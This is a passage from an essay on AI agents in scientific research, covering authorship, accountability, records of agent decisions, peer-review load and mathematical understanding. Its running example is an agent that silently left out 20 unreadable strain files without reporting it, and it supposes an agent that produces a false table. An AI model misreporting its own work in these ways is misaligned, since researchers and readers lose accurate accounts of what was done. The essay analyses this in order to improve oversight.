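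The gap also affects blame much more than the other parts of responsibility. The microbiologist can retract a false result whether or not the mistake was her fault. OpenAI carried out this duty to correct in October when it withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts, although no person had written the faulty arguments. The microbiologist can explain the result only if someone kept a record of what the agent did.

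### Papers that no single author understands

Science already depends on work that no single person can vouch for. In his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to trust the others' skill and honesty. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence herself, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

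Levy uses such collaborations to criticise COPE. He agrees that an AI can't answer for a paper, but points out that many human authors can't either. A statistician may analyse the data from a medical trial without understanding the hypothesis, and a doctor who runs the trial at one hospital may be unable to judge the statistics. If authors must be able to answer for the whole paper, many current authors would not qualify, and in some large projects nobody would.

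Levy describes three ways to make the rules consistent. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, but they might then have to accept AI authors. They could apply it strictly and create a lesser category for contributors who can't answer for the whole paper. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy thinks the last option would change current practice the least, because it would keep nearly all human authors and still exclude AI.

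The comparison supports Levy's claim that one person doesn't need to understand everything. But it doesn't show that an agent can replace a human colleague, because large collaborations usually have someone who can answer for each part. If the statistician had left out 20 strains, the microbiologist could have asked him why, and he would have had good reason to answer honestly, since a lie could end his career. Mo notes that people can also question an agent, but that its explanation may not match how it produced the result, and that it loses nothing if the explanation is wrong.

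Human collaborations don't always meet this standard. Levy points out that some scientific models have developed over so many years that nobody can reconstruct why they work as they do. Scientists can still have good reasons to trust such a model if its predictions have been accurate, just as they trust a thermometer whose workings they have never seen. An agent could earn trust in the same way. But a thermometer does only one thing, while an agent that has handled 50 datasets well may make a new kind of choice with the next one.

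How much this matters depends on the field. Mo uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone discovers an idea and how others justify it. A chemist can get an idea from a dream and still test it properly. Similarly, nobody has to know how a model found a proof if Lean can check every step. The microbiologist's result has no such check, because her conclusion depends on which data went into the analysis.

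### The duties of the person who uses the agent

Resnik and colleagues propose that scientists who use an agent should oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the research after publication. They want scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student or a postdoctoral researcher who will make some mistakes and need critical feedback. People should be involved from the start and at the important decisions. If an agent has already done nearly everything, a scientist could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment.

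An obvious objection is that this takes away much of the benefit of using an agent. Resnik and colleagues reply that accountability and rigour shouldn't be sacrificed for efficiency, and that agents are too new to trust without close supervision. They accept that some routine work, such as screening molecules, may eventually need less supervision. Good oversight doesn't always mean repeating the agent's work, since the missing strains needed only a quick check at the right point. But the scientist has to know which points to check, and that becomes harder as agents produce more work.

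A more difficult objection is that science doesn't usually treat supervisors this way. If a student secretly makes up data, the head of the laboratory isn't usually fully responsible. Resnik and colleagues sympathise, but argue that somebody must be accountable for a serious problem, and an AI agent can't be. That is a good reason to make the scientist correct the paper, but a weaker reason to blame her, because needing someone to blame doesn't make her guilty.

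How much the microbiologist deserves blame should depend on how carefully she checked the agent's paper. Under US federal rules, an institution can find a scientist guilty of misconduct for acting recklessly, even without intent to deceive. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. By that standard, she was reckless if she submitted the paper without reading it. If she read it carefully but never counted the strains, "negligent" is a fairer description. If she did count them, but the agent had produced a false table that listed all 60, she may have done nothing wrong, though she would still have to retract the paper. Resnik and colleagues note that a misconduct case based on an agent's actions would be unprecedented, and that institutions need clearer guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

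### Should someone else vouch for the result?

One alternative is to create a separate role, a "certifying author", for a named person who vouches for a result's accuracy without claiming to have produced it. This would solve the problem of papers with no eligible author. The AI's contribution would appear in a description of the work. OpenAI's promise to take responsibility for proofs that its staff didn't find is similar, except that a company is responsible instead of a named person.

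A certifying author would help only if they had the original files, the agent's records, and enough time to examine them. One who read only the microbiologist's paper would have approved it, because the paper looked fine. Levy similarly argues that if being accountable under ICMJE's fourth condition only means being able to arrange an investigation when someone finds a problem, a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do it.

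It may also be hard to find people willing to be certifying authors. They have little reason to accept if they get the blame for a bad result but no credit for a good one. Journals could list certification as a separate contribution, so that universities could consider it in hiring and promotion.

### Should anyone publish what nobody understands?

A stricter answer is that scientists shouldn't publish results that no person understands. Resnik and colleagues' position points in this direction. If a paper had no eligible human author, they would require people to contribute more rather than name the agent as an author. A paper to which nobody had contributed enough would therefore have no one to sign it.

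Such a rule would prevent people from signing things they can't explain, but it could delay important results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, is valuable to mathematicians even though they have learned little from it. A better rule for mathematics might let people publish a formally checked proof that nobody fully understands, if they clearly say that nobody does and someone has checked that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one.

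The rule wouldn't have helped with the drug target. The claim that "strains with this mutation survive more often" is easy to understand, and the microbiologist could have explained it well, but it was false. A person can understand a conclusion without knowing how an agent reached it, and a paper based on a mistake in the data can still be clear and persuasive.

### What developers and institutions owe

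If the agent's code skips unreadable files in the microbiologist's laboratory, it may do the same in a hundred others, and only the developer can fix the problem for all of them. This is a strong argument for giving developers some responsibility, especially if they knew about the fault or had claimed that the agent reports all excluded data.

Some proposed rules conflict with this. *AI and authorship* proposes that human authors be "solely accountable" for everything they submit, including work by analytic agents. The advantage of this rule is that a journal always knows whom to contact, and authors can't blame software for careless work. But a journal can hold the authors fully responsible for the paper without excusing the developer of a faulty product. For example, the microbiologist can owe readers a correction even if the developer owes her or the drug company compensation.

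The Silicon Reckoner reader who stressed accountability proposed that a company that wants credit for its AI's good results should also accept liability for the bad ones. This is fair when the company runs the research itself, as OpenAI did with its proofs. When an outsider uses a released model, the company has much less control over the question, the data and the checks, so its share of the liability should usually be smaller.

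Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell agents to try to avoid liability, and suggest this could create pressure to give AI systems legal status, as corporations have. The part of COPE's argument that relies on AI not being a legal entity would then no longer apply. But legal status would be a poor substitute for a responsible person, because an agent with no money can't compensate anyone, and companies could use it to shield themselves from claims. Resnik and colleagues also think the law may change slowly. American corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years but still can't be inventors under patent law.

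Universities could share responsibility because they influence how much time scientists have to check results. A university that encourages its staff to use agents and promotes those who publish more papers makes this kind of mistake more likely. It could require a second person to compare the original data with the final analysis before a laboratory submits a paper. This check would probably have caught the missing strains, while a rule about whom to blame would have applied only after the drug company had lost two years.

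### Recording what the agent decided

All these answers require someone to find out what the agent did. Most journals ask only whether the authors used AI and for what purpose. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues that a brief disclosure is often enough for grammar corrections, but that more substantial uses need a structured record. The record should describe the task, the model, the kind of input, what happened to the output and how a person checked it.

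Disclosure has become more common, but *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers that disclose AI use do not reliably share their code or data, even when the disclosure names the tool and describes its purpose. The microbiologist could have satisfied many journals by writing "We used an AI agent to analyse the data", but readers could not have discovered the missing strains from that sentence.

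The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) is developing a global standard that could require more. Its draft, circulated for consultation from July to October, covers every research task that might influence the results, their interpretation or how scientists report them. That would clearly include the data analysis in the example.

*AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI influenced. Trattner is particularly concerned that AI now helps scientists decide what to study. For the drug target, an entry that shows readers which decision to check might read: "Left out 20 strains from one hospital because the files were unreadable. Decided by the agent. Not reviewed."

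Such a record can include only the decisions that somebody notices. The microbiologist didn't know that the agent had skipped the files, and the agent didn't report it. Mo therefore wants research software to log an agent's actions automatically, including its prompts, outputs and decisions. The software would also record which conclusions depend on which data, so that if someone corrected the hospital's files, it could flag the drug target for review.

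Mo cites an evaluation of two AI research systems by Luo and colleagues, who needed the logs and code to detect problems such as cherry-picked datasets. This supports keeping logs, but they can be hard to interpret. An agent that runs for a week may record tens of thousands of actions, and its failure to read a file could appear as only one line. Keeping a full log for investigations and a short list of important decisions for reviewers would probably work better than keeping a log alone. Software could compile part of the list by flagging every step that reduces the amount of data.

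Mo also proposes naming the person responsible for checking each of the AI's contributions. Otherwise, everyone in a team of five may assume that someone else has checked the agent's analysis. Levy similarly suggests that authors answer for their own parts, but under Mo's proposal people would also answer for parts an agent produced. This could still leave mistakes between two parts undetected, so someone has to check that the parts fit together.

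Mo acknowledges that records take storage and effort and can threaten privacy if the research involves sensitive data. Resnik and colleagues suggest an easier addition, a unique identifier for each agent, like the serial number of a microscope. If several laboratories reported that the same agent had skipped files, others that had used it could recheck their results. But developers update agents often, so the identifier would have to show which version a laboratory had used.

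### What scientists want to keep under human control

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would need before trusting AI agents with their studies. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports that many were happy to delegate time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. They hoped this would give them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

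They wanted people to keep the job of verifying the results. Several said they checked AI answers against the original publications instead of relying on summaries. They worried about small mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that find only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 grouped their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concluded that even a correct result may be unsuitable for science if researchers can't inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent opened confidential files without permission.

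Ai2 also concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to test those agents. It suggests testing whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence, uses only the files it is allowed to, and processes data as an established human workflow would. The data-processing test could include unreadable files to see whether the agent reports them.

Seventeen people can't represent scientists in general, and these may be more interested in AI than most because Ai2 found them through a network it built during earlier surveys. Ai2 also develops AI tools for science. The interviews are more useful for identifying concerns than for estimating how common they are. Some participants were excited about faster progress, while others worried about whether science would still need them.

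Some researchers also worried about losing expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing from producing it. Such a scientist can still sign a paper and retract it if someone else finds a mistake, but will struggle to explain the result or notice that 20 strains are missing.

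## Can people check results as fast as machines produce them?

People can't check most results as fast as AI research agents produce them. Mathematics comes closest, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In biology and materials science, a person or a robot has to run an experiment. Journals and conferences also rely on volunteers to read the papers. Unless checking speeds up too, more ideas may not lead to more knowledge.

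### Cheap ideas and slow tests

*Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 essay from Google DeepMind, divides research into generating ideas, searching for the best candidate solution, and validation, which means testing whether the candidate works. With agents, the first two take much less time and human effort, since Co-Scientist can rank hypotheses within days and AlphaEvolve can score programs without supervision. Agents haven't done the same for validation, which needs equipment, materials and time. The essay refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that science advances through conjectures and refutations. In his terms, refutation is still slow and expensive even though agents can now produce conjectures quickly.

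Mistakes in an agent's output add to the work of checking it. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist project, says in the essay that a single made-up claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and that finding it may take an expert. An agent can easily write a longer report, but the expert then needs more time to read it. Natarajan wants agents to identify where their output is uncertain, as AlphaFold2 does with its confidence scores. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this reliably for open-ended scientific reasoning.

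Google DeepMind stands to gain from this argument, because it builds agents and wants governments to fund laboratories that could test their ideas. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues came to the same conclusion in their roadmap for the US Department of Energy. In July they knew of no system that had made a truly new discovery and confirmed it with its own experiments from start to finish. The Chalmers yeast laboratory's aminoadipate result, announced two months later, comes close, although people chose the field and did some manual work.

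### What more ideas are worth to a full laboratory

Suppose an agent gives the microbiologist 1,000 hypotheses about gentamicin resistance, of which 50 are true. She screens them with a program that estimates which ones are worth testing. It passes 80% of the true hypotheses, which is 40, and 10% of the 950 false ones, which is 95. Her laboratory can run 135 tests a year, enough to test every hypothesis that passed and find the 40 true ones. The screen is very useful, because a random 135 from the original list would have included only about seven true ones.

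The next year, the agent produces ten times as many hypotheses: 10,000, of which 500 are true. The screen passes 400 true and 950 false ones, 1,350 in total. The laboratory can still test only 135, so nine in ten of those that pass go untested. If she picks those 135 at random, she again finds about 40 true ones.

The table shows what she would gain from changing one thing at a time in the second year.

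| Change | Hypotheses that pass | Share of these that are true | True hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 30% | 40 |
| Screen passes 90% of true hypotheses instead of 80% | 1,400 | 32% | 43 |
| Screen passes 5% of false hypotheses instead of 10% | 875 | 46% | 62 |
| 10% of the agent's hypotheses are true instead of 5% | 1,700 | 47% | 64 |
| Laboratory can run 270 tests instead of 135 | 1,350 | 30% | 80 |
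| Screen passes 1% of false hypotheses instead of 10% | 495 | 81% | 109 |

Doubling the laboratory's capacity helps more than halving the number of false hypotheses that pass the screen or doubling the share of hypotheses that are true, but it is probably also the most expensive of the three. A screen that passed slightly under 3% of false hypotheses would help as much as doubling the laboratory, and might cost less to build. Passing more of the true hypotheses hardly helps, because the laboratory already gets more of them than it can test.

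In the first year, though, doubling the laboratory would have left half of it empty, and a screen with fewer false passes would have saved tests without finding anything new. So she should check whether her laboratory is full before deciding what to improve.

The extra ideas can still be valuable if the screen ranks them well. With 10,000 hypotheses, she can use a stricter cut-off. If it passed only 20% of the true hypotheses and 0.5% of the false ones, about 148 would pass, and her 135 tests would find about 90 true ones. But this works only if the highest scores are the most reliable, and nobody has shown that for Co-Scientist's ratings on open research questions.

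### Formal proof

Mathematicians can check proofs written in Lean without a laboratory, and checking can be faster than discovery. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours to find and 17 hours to translate into Lean and verify.

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and small details can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. If a mathematician writes "p − q is less than 10" to say that two natural numbers are close together, the statement is true whenever q is larger than p. An expert can usually check a statement and its definitions much faster than a 166-page proof. But some areas of mathematics are still hard to express in a formal language, and in those areas people have to read the proof itself.

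### First Proof

The First Proof challenge has shown how much work this reading takes. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof* (2026), a paper with ten questions from their own research. They had never made the answers public, so no model could have learned them. Google DeepMind says that its agent Aletheia solved six within the allotted week, the best result. One component of Aletheia writes proofs, and another looks for flaws in them and sends them back for revision.

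However, the figure of six is the company's own. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers neither graded the solutions nor enforced any rules in the first round. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", and it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped.

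For the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves and asked expert referees to grade the answers. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its agent, also called ProofCouncil, solved six of the ten problems with at most minor revisions needed, for about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, asked once per problem, solved four at about $12 each.

In the third round, on 14 October, five systems had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine and GPT-6 Astra seven, while the others passed four, three and none. A wrong solution could lose points, but a blank page or an honest partial answer scored zero. A system that solves six problems and leaves four blank is more useful than one that solves six and submits four convincing but wrong proofs, because referees have to spend time finding the mistakes.

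Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Referees can manage ten problems with short solutions, but they would struggle with hundreds of manuscripts like those OpenAI released in October. Luong thinks automatic checking must become standard and should combine Lean with programs that can assess ordinary mathematical writing. Lean alone can't solve this problem, because mathematicians may still not understand a proof that Lean has verified.

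### What automated laboratories can do

A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known automated laboratories. Its robots mix powders, bake them, scan the products with X-rays and test battery materials (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. The laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that speed, the microbiologist could test all 1,350 of her hypotheses in about five weeks.

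Her experiments might not speed up much, though, because robots can't make cells grow faster. At Chalmers, each batch of yeast grew for 20 hours. More robots could grow more batches at once, but ten experiments that each depend on the previous result would still take over eight days. Automation therefore helps most when a laboratory can run many tests at once instead of having to learn from one before designing the next.

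People also have to step in when something goes wrong. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at A-Lab, the experiments stop, and the robots can't always restart them. A graduate student gets an alert, sometimes at night, and tries to fix it remotely. If this happened once a day and the student took four hours to respond, the laboratory would lose a sixth of its working time. The Chalmers laboratory needed some manual work too. Laboratories should report the number of interventions per hundred experiments along with their speed, since a fast robot that often stops may not test many hypotheses.

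Fast results can also be wrong. After critics questioned the compounds A-Lab reported in 2023, its team had to correct the paper. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, apparently describing the same correction, write that the compounds were new to a prediction platform but not necessarily to science. The example with 135 tests assumed the laboratory is always right. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of the 95 false hypotheses, about five of the microbiologist's 45 "discoveries" would be false.

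Governments and investors are paying for more laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network, and the companies Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised about $500 million and $300 million, respectively. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues caution that several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence. Google DeepMind suggests that public laboratories rent out bench space and time on their equipment. Renting could expand testing sooner than building new robotic laboratories, and it would include fields poorly suited to robots.

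### The load on peer review

Scientists also check each other's work through peer review, and the number of papers is growing much faster than the number of reviewers. ICLR (2026) reports that the conference received 19,525 submissions in 2026, up 68% from 11,603 in 2025. The number of reviewers rose by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. In a social media post, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for the 2027 conference.

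The problem extends beyond one conference. The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv, the main online archive for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, received a record 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Since October, it has limited each author to two submissions a month. arXiv says AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can write.

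ICLR now limits submissions too, and if authors exceed their quota, it rejects the excess papers at random. One reason is that many authors submit papers but can't help with reviewing. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the committee. A quota protects reviewers' time, but it restricts careful researchers with several good papers as much as people who generate bad ones.

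### Trials of AI-assisted review

AI can write reviews quickly. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. It examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched the web for related work and then criticised its own draft. It gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers.

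Of the authors and committee members who answered a survey, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but also more likely to contain errors and to focus on minor points. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. People who liked or disliked the experiment may have been more likely to respond than those who were indifferent.

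Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64% of them, while a language model given a single prompt found 43%. The system found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. This suggests that AI could take over some of the technical checking while people decide which papers matter.

Another trial shows how hard it is to control what reviewers do. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at ICML, another large machine learning conference, to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The policies had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using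 a language model, which would have made the groups more alike. Neither policy allowed AI to judge the papers, so the trial didn't test what would happen if it did.

The most favourable result for AI comes from two Harvard professors who run a paid service for human reviews. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports that they compared 134 of the service's reviews with Claude's. An AI judge preferred Claude's every time. Three former journal editors preferred Claude's in 87% of comparisons, but they looked at only ten pairs. The result is more convincing because the professors had expected to find a good case for human reviewers, though the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

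Authors can also use AI to find mistakes before reviewers see a paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives them private feedback. ICLR reports that, in a survey about the tool's use at ICML, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Such feedback could spare reviewers some work, but it could also make weak papers look better without making their main idea more important.

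Some journals still forbid reviewers to use AI. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that uploading a confidential manuscript could expose its contents to an AI company. It cites the disputes over Anthropic's enzymes and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A journal could reduce this risk by running its own approved system, but it would still have to trust reviewers not to use another.

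### When similar models write and review

If one language model writes a paper and a similar model reviews it, both may make the same mistake. Suppose 100 papers each contain a serious flaw, and two reviewers each catch 70% of such flaws. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, nine flawed papers get past both. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and always miss the same flaws, 30 get through, so the second review adds nothing. The same problem arises when an author uses the reviewing model to revise a paper before submission, because the remaining flaws will tend to be those the model misses.

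Studies disagree about whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. The reviewers could have been biased, or the AI-written papers could have been better.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and papers written with AI were weaker on average. This made the reviewers seem to favour papers written with AI, but the apparent favouritism disappeared after controlling for quality. Reviews written entirely by AI gave such similar scores to good and bad papers that they were little help in choosing between them. Leniency may therefore be a bigger problem than favouritism, especially at a conference that has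 to reject most of its submissions.

A common reply to the worry about circularity is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A model that made mistakes while looking for a proof can still produce one that Lean accepts, and Lean doesn't share the model's blind spots. For the same reason, a model may be able to spot a wrong equation in a paper it couldn't have written.

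The reply is much weaker when the evidence isn't in the paper. No reviewer, human or AI, could have noticed that 20 bacterial strains were missing, because the paper didn't mention them. To check whether a drug blocks a protein, somebody has to repeat the experiment, which may take as long as the original. Checking a wrong answer can also be slow, since a referee may spend days looking for the one bad step in a convincing proof.

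The experiment with planted errors supports the reply for some kinds of mistake, but it is also circular, because one language model invented the errors and another judged whether the reviews had found them. Conferences could get a better estimate by asking people to plant the errors, since a model is unlikely to invent the kinds of mistake it can't recognise.

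## What would science gain and lose if AI did most of the work?

If AI did most of the work, science would probably produce more results, and sooner, but people might understand fewer of them and get less practice at judging them. More reliable agents and faster checking wouldn't remove these worries, because people could lose understanding and skill even if every result were correct.

### The case for autonomy

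Scientists have to learn more than they used to before they can contribute. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, so its members study longer, specialise more narrowly and rely more on teams. He found that the age at which American inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade.

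AI companies can avoid most of this cost because they train a model once and can then run thousands of copies, whereas every new microbiologist has to start from school. The mathematician Jeremy Avigad (2026) points out in *The Future of Mathematics* that today's models have also seen the entire mathematical literature and never get tired. Agents can also supply skills that a team lacks. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks this could bring division of labour to his field, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. Until now, mathematicians have had to frame a problem, find a strategy, carry it out, check it and write it up themselves.

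Science also seems to need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues define research productivity like this:

research productivity = rate of progress / number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues give computer chips as one example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the number of chip researchers, which they estimated from research spending, rose about 18-fold. Because the rate of progress stayed the same, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years. If this continued, keeping up the pace for another 20 years would take four times as many researchers.

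Researchers haven't necessarily become worse at their jobs, because progress here means percentage growth, and each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings put together. But keeping up the same percentage growth will take much more research. No country can keep quadrupling its number of scientists to do it, though it could run more AI agents.

That is an argument for autonomy, not just better assistants. If an agent needs an hour of a scientist's attention for every eight hours it works, she can supervise at most eight agents, even if she does nothing else. To get more research out of the same number of people, the agents have to work with less supervision.

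People can also die because research is slow. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (Murray et al., 2022) estimated that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. If a new antibiotic could prevent a tenth of these, each year of delay would mean about 127,000 more deaths. A scientist would need a very good reason to hold back an agent's promising drug until she fully understood it. However, if agents find the drug two years sooner but trials and manufacturing take as long as before, patients get it at most two years sooner.

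Kohli's forecast that AI will enable dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years would strengthen the case if it came true. But he runs a science programme at a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in the forecast. It is also very ambitious, since dozens of breakthroughs would outnumber the 15 Nobel Prizes awarded in science over five years. The forecast could also come true without autonomous agents, since AlphaFold2, a narrow prediction system, has already led to a Nobel Prize.

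### What it means to understand something

Many scientists want more than correct answers. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, a *Daedalus* essay that poses ten questions about research by machines, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

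Some early twentieth-century philosophers thought that understanding was just a feeling and had no place in a theory of science. In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a definition that doesn't depend on feelings. On their account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing exact calculations.

For example, suppose gentamicin-resistant bacteria survive because they pump the drug out. A microbiologist who understands this can infer that blocking the pump should make the drug work again. If she only has a program that correctly predicts which strains survive, she has no reason to think of blocking the pump.

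The definition helped Krenn's group improve its software. Krenn is a physicist whose programs design experiments, and his group usually needed weeks to work out why a design worked. The group then built an algorithm, Theseus, that represents each design as a graph and removes every part the design doesn't need. People can usually understand the simplified designs immediately. In one case, the physicists saw why a method of entangling simple quantum systems worked and extended it to more complex ones.

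Krenn and two other physicists used AI to find more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. In theory, the designs should be more sensitive than existing detectors. The physicists could calculate that the designs would work, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why.

De Regt and Dieks' definition of understanding doesn't require the one who understands to be human, so an AI system could understand something that no person does. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker argues that this wouldn't be enough for science, because people must be able to share, question and build on scientific knowledge. She says that astronomers adopted Newton's theory of gravity because it explained more than Ptolemy's model of the planets, not because it predicted more. This is hard to establish, since Newton's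 theory also made excellent predictions.

Copernicus is a better example. Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions would have chosen Ptolemy's model. But most astronomers of the time chose it too, so the case shows that judging a theory by its predictions alone is dangerous, but doesn't show that people reliably avoid doing so.

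### The mathematicians' open letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published an open letter about AI. Tao signed it and posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It argues that AI companies want to solve famous problems to show how good their models are, whereas mathematicians use the same problems to measure and improve their understanding.

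A solution to a mathematical problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss it, simplify it and connect it to earlier results until it was clear enough for a student textbook. If a company rushes out a proof and moves on to the next problem, perhaps nobody will do this work. The signatories fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

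Mathematicians who spend years on a proof also gain expertise, find new questions and learn which approaches fail. Tao thinks AI-assisted proofs can reach the result efficiently but lose these benefits, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares this to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

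Tao has become more critical since then. In an October lecture, he said that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). In November, he told the podcast Hard Fork that AI companies were sitting on a "pile of toxic waste", meaning proofs they publish after minimal cleanup (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). He still calls AI "a wonderful tool". In *Math 2.0* (2026), his note on the lecture, he describes a future in which AI supports the mathematical community and its understanding.

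The signatories also have an interest here, since solving hard problems made them famous, and they don't say what they want companies to do differently. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports on interviews with more than 20 other mathematicians at a July conference, before the Navier–Stokes proof. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was much less optimistic. He expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians "very shortly" and was joining OpenAI's safety team.

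But the main argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If people value proofs mainly as evidence of understanding, a proof that nobody understands is worth less to them, even if it is correct.

### Can people study the results afterwards?

People can still study a machine's proof after it appears, as they study each other's. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at UCLA, imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of AI-generated ideas, with AI's help. He believes AI systems already produce "beautiful new ideas", so people would have plenty to learn. Avigad is less impressed and says the AI solutions so far combine existing techniques. If he is right, experts should find most of them easier to digest but will learn less from them.

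The main difficulty is the amount of work. OpenAI's October release contained 372 groups of results. If five mathematicians spent a year studying each group, the work would take 1,860 person-years. The model needed an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution, according to the blog post *New Math from OpenAI*. Studying only the most important tenth would still take 186 person-years, and OpenAI could release another collection before mathematicians finished. This is why Sahai thinks the world will need many more mathematicians.

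Mathematicians also have little incentive to explain a result somebody else has already announced. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes how, after leaving academia, he announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up as part of a broader theory. He later realised that by claiming the result, he had removed the incentive for anyone else to do so. An AI company that publishes hundreds of proofs could have the same effect on whole fields.

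Universities could change this by rewarding explanations. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit traditionally given to proofs of open problems. Tao suggests building libraries of rough machine proofs for people to improve. Both ideas would make it easier for mathematicians to build careers on understanding what AI has found.

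AI could also help with the explaining. Krenn and Champion propose an "AI teacher" that answers questions, draws diagrams and sets exercises to test its students' understanding. They think this may work better than trying to read an AI system's internal workings, since people learn from each other by talking, not by examining each other's brains. But they know of no practical effort to build one, and they wonder what would motivate scientists who had gone from explorers to students.

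### Do useful results have to wait?

People can also use results that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Biologists find AlphaFold2 useful even though it predicts a protein's shape but not how the protein folds.

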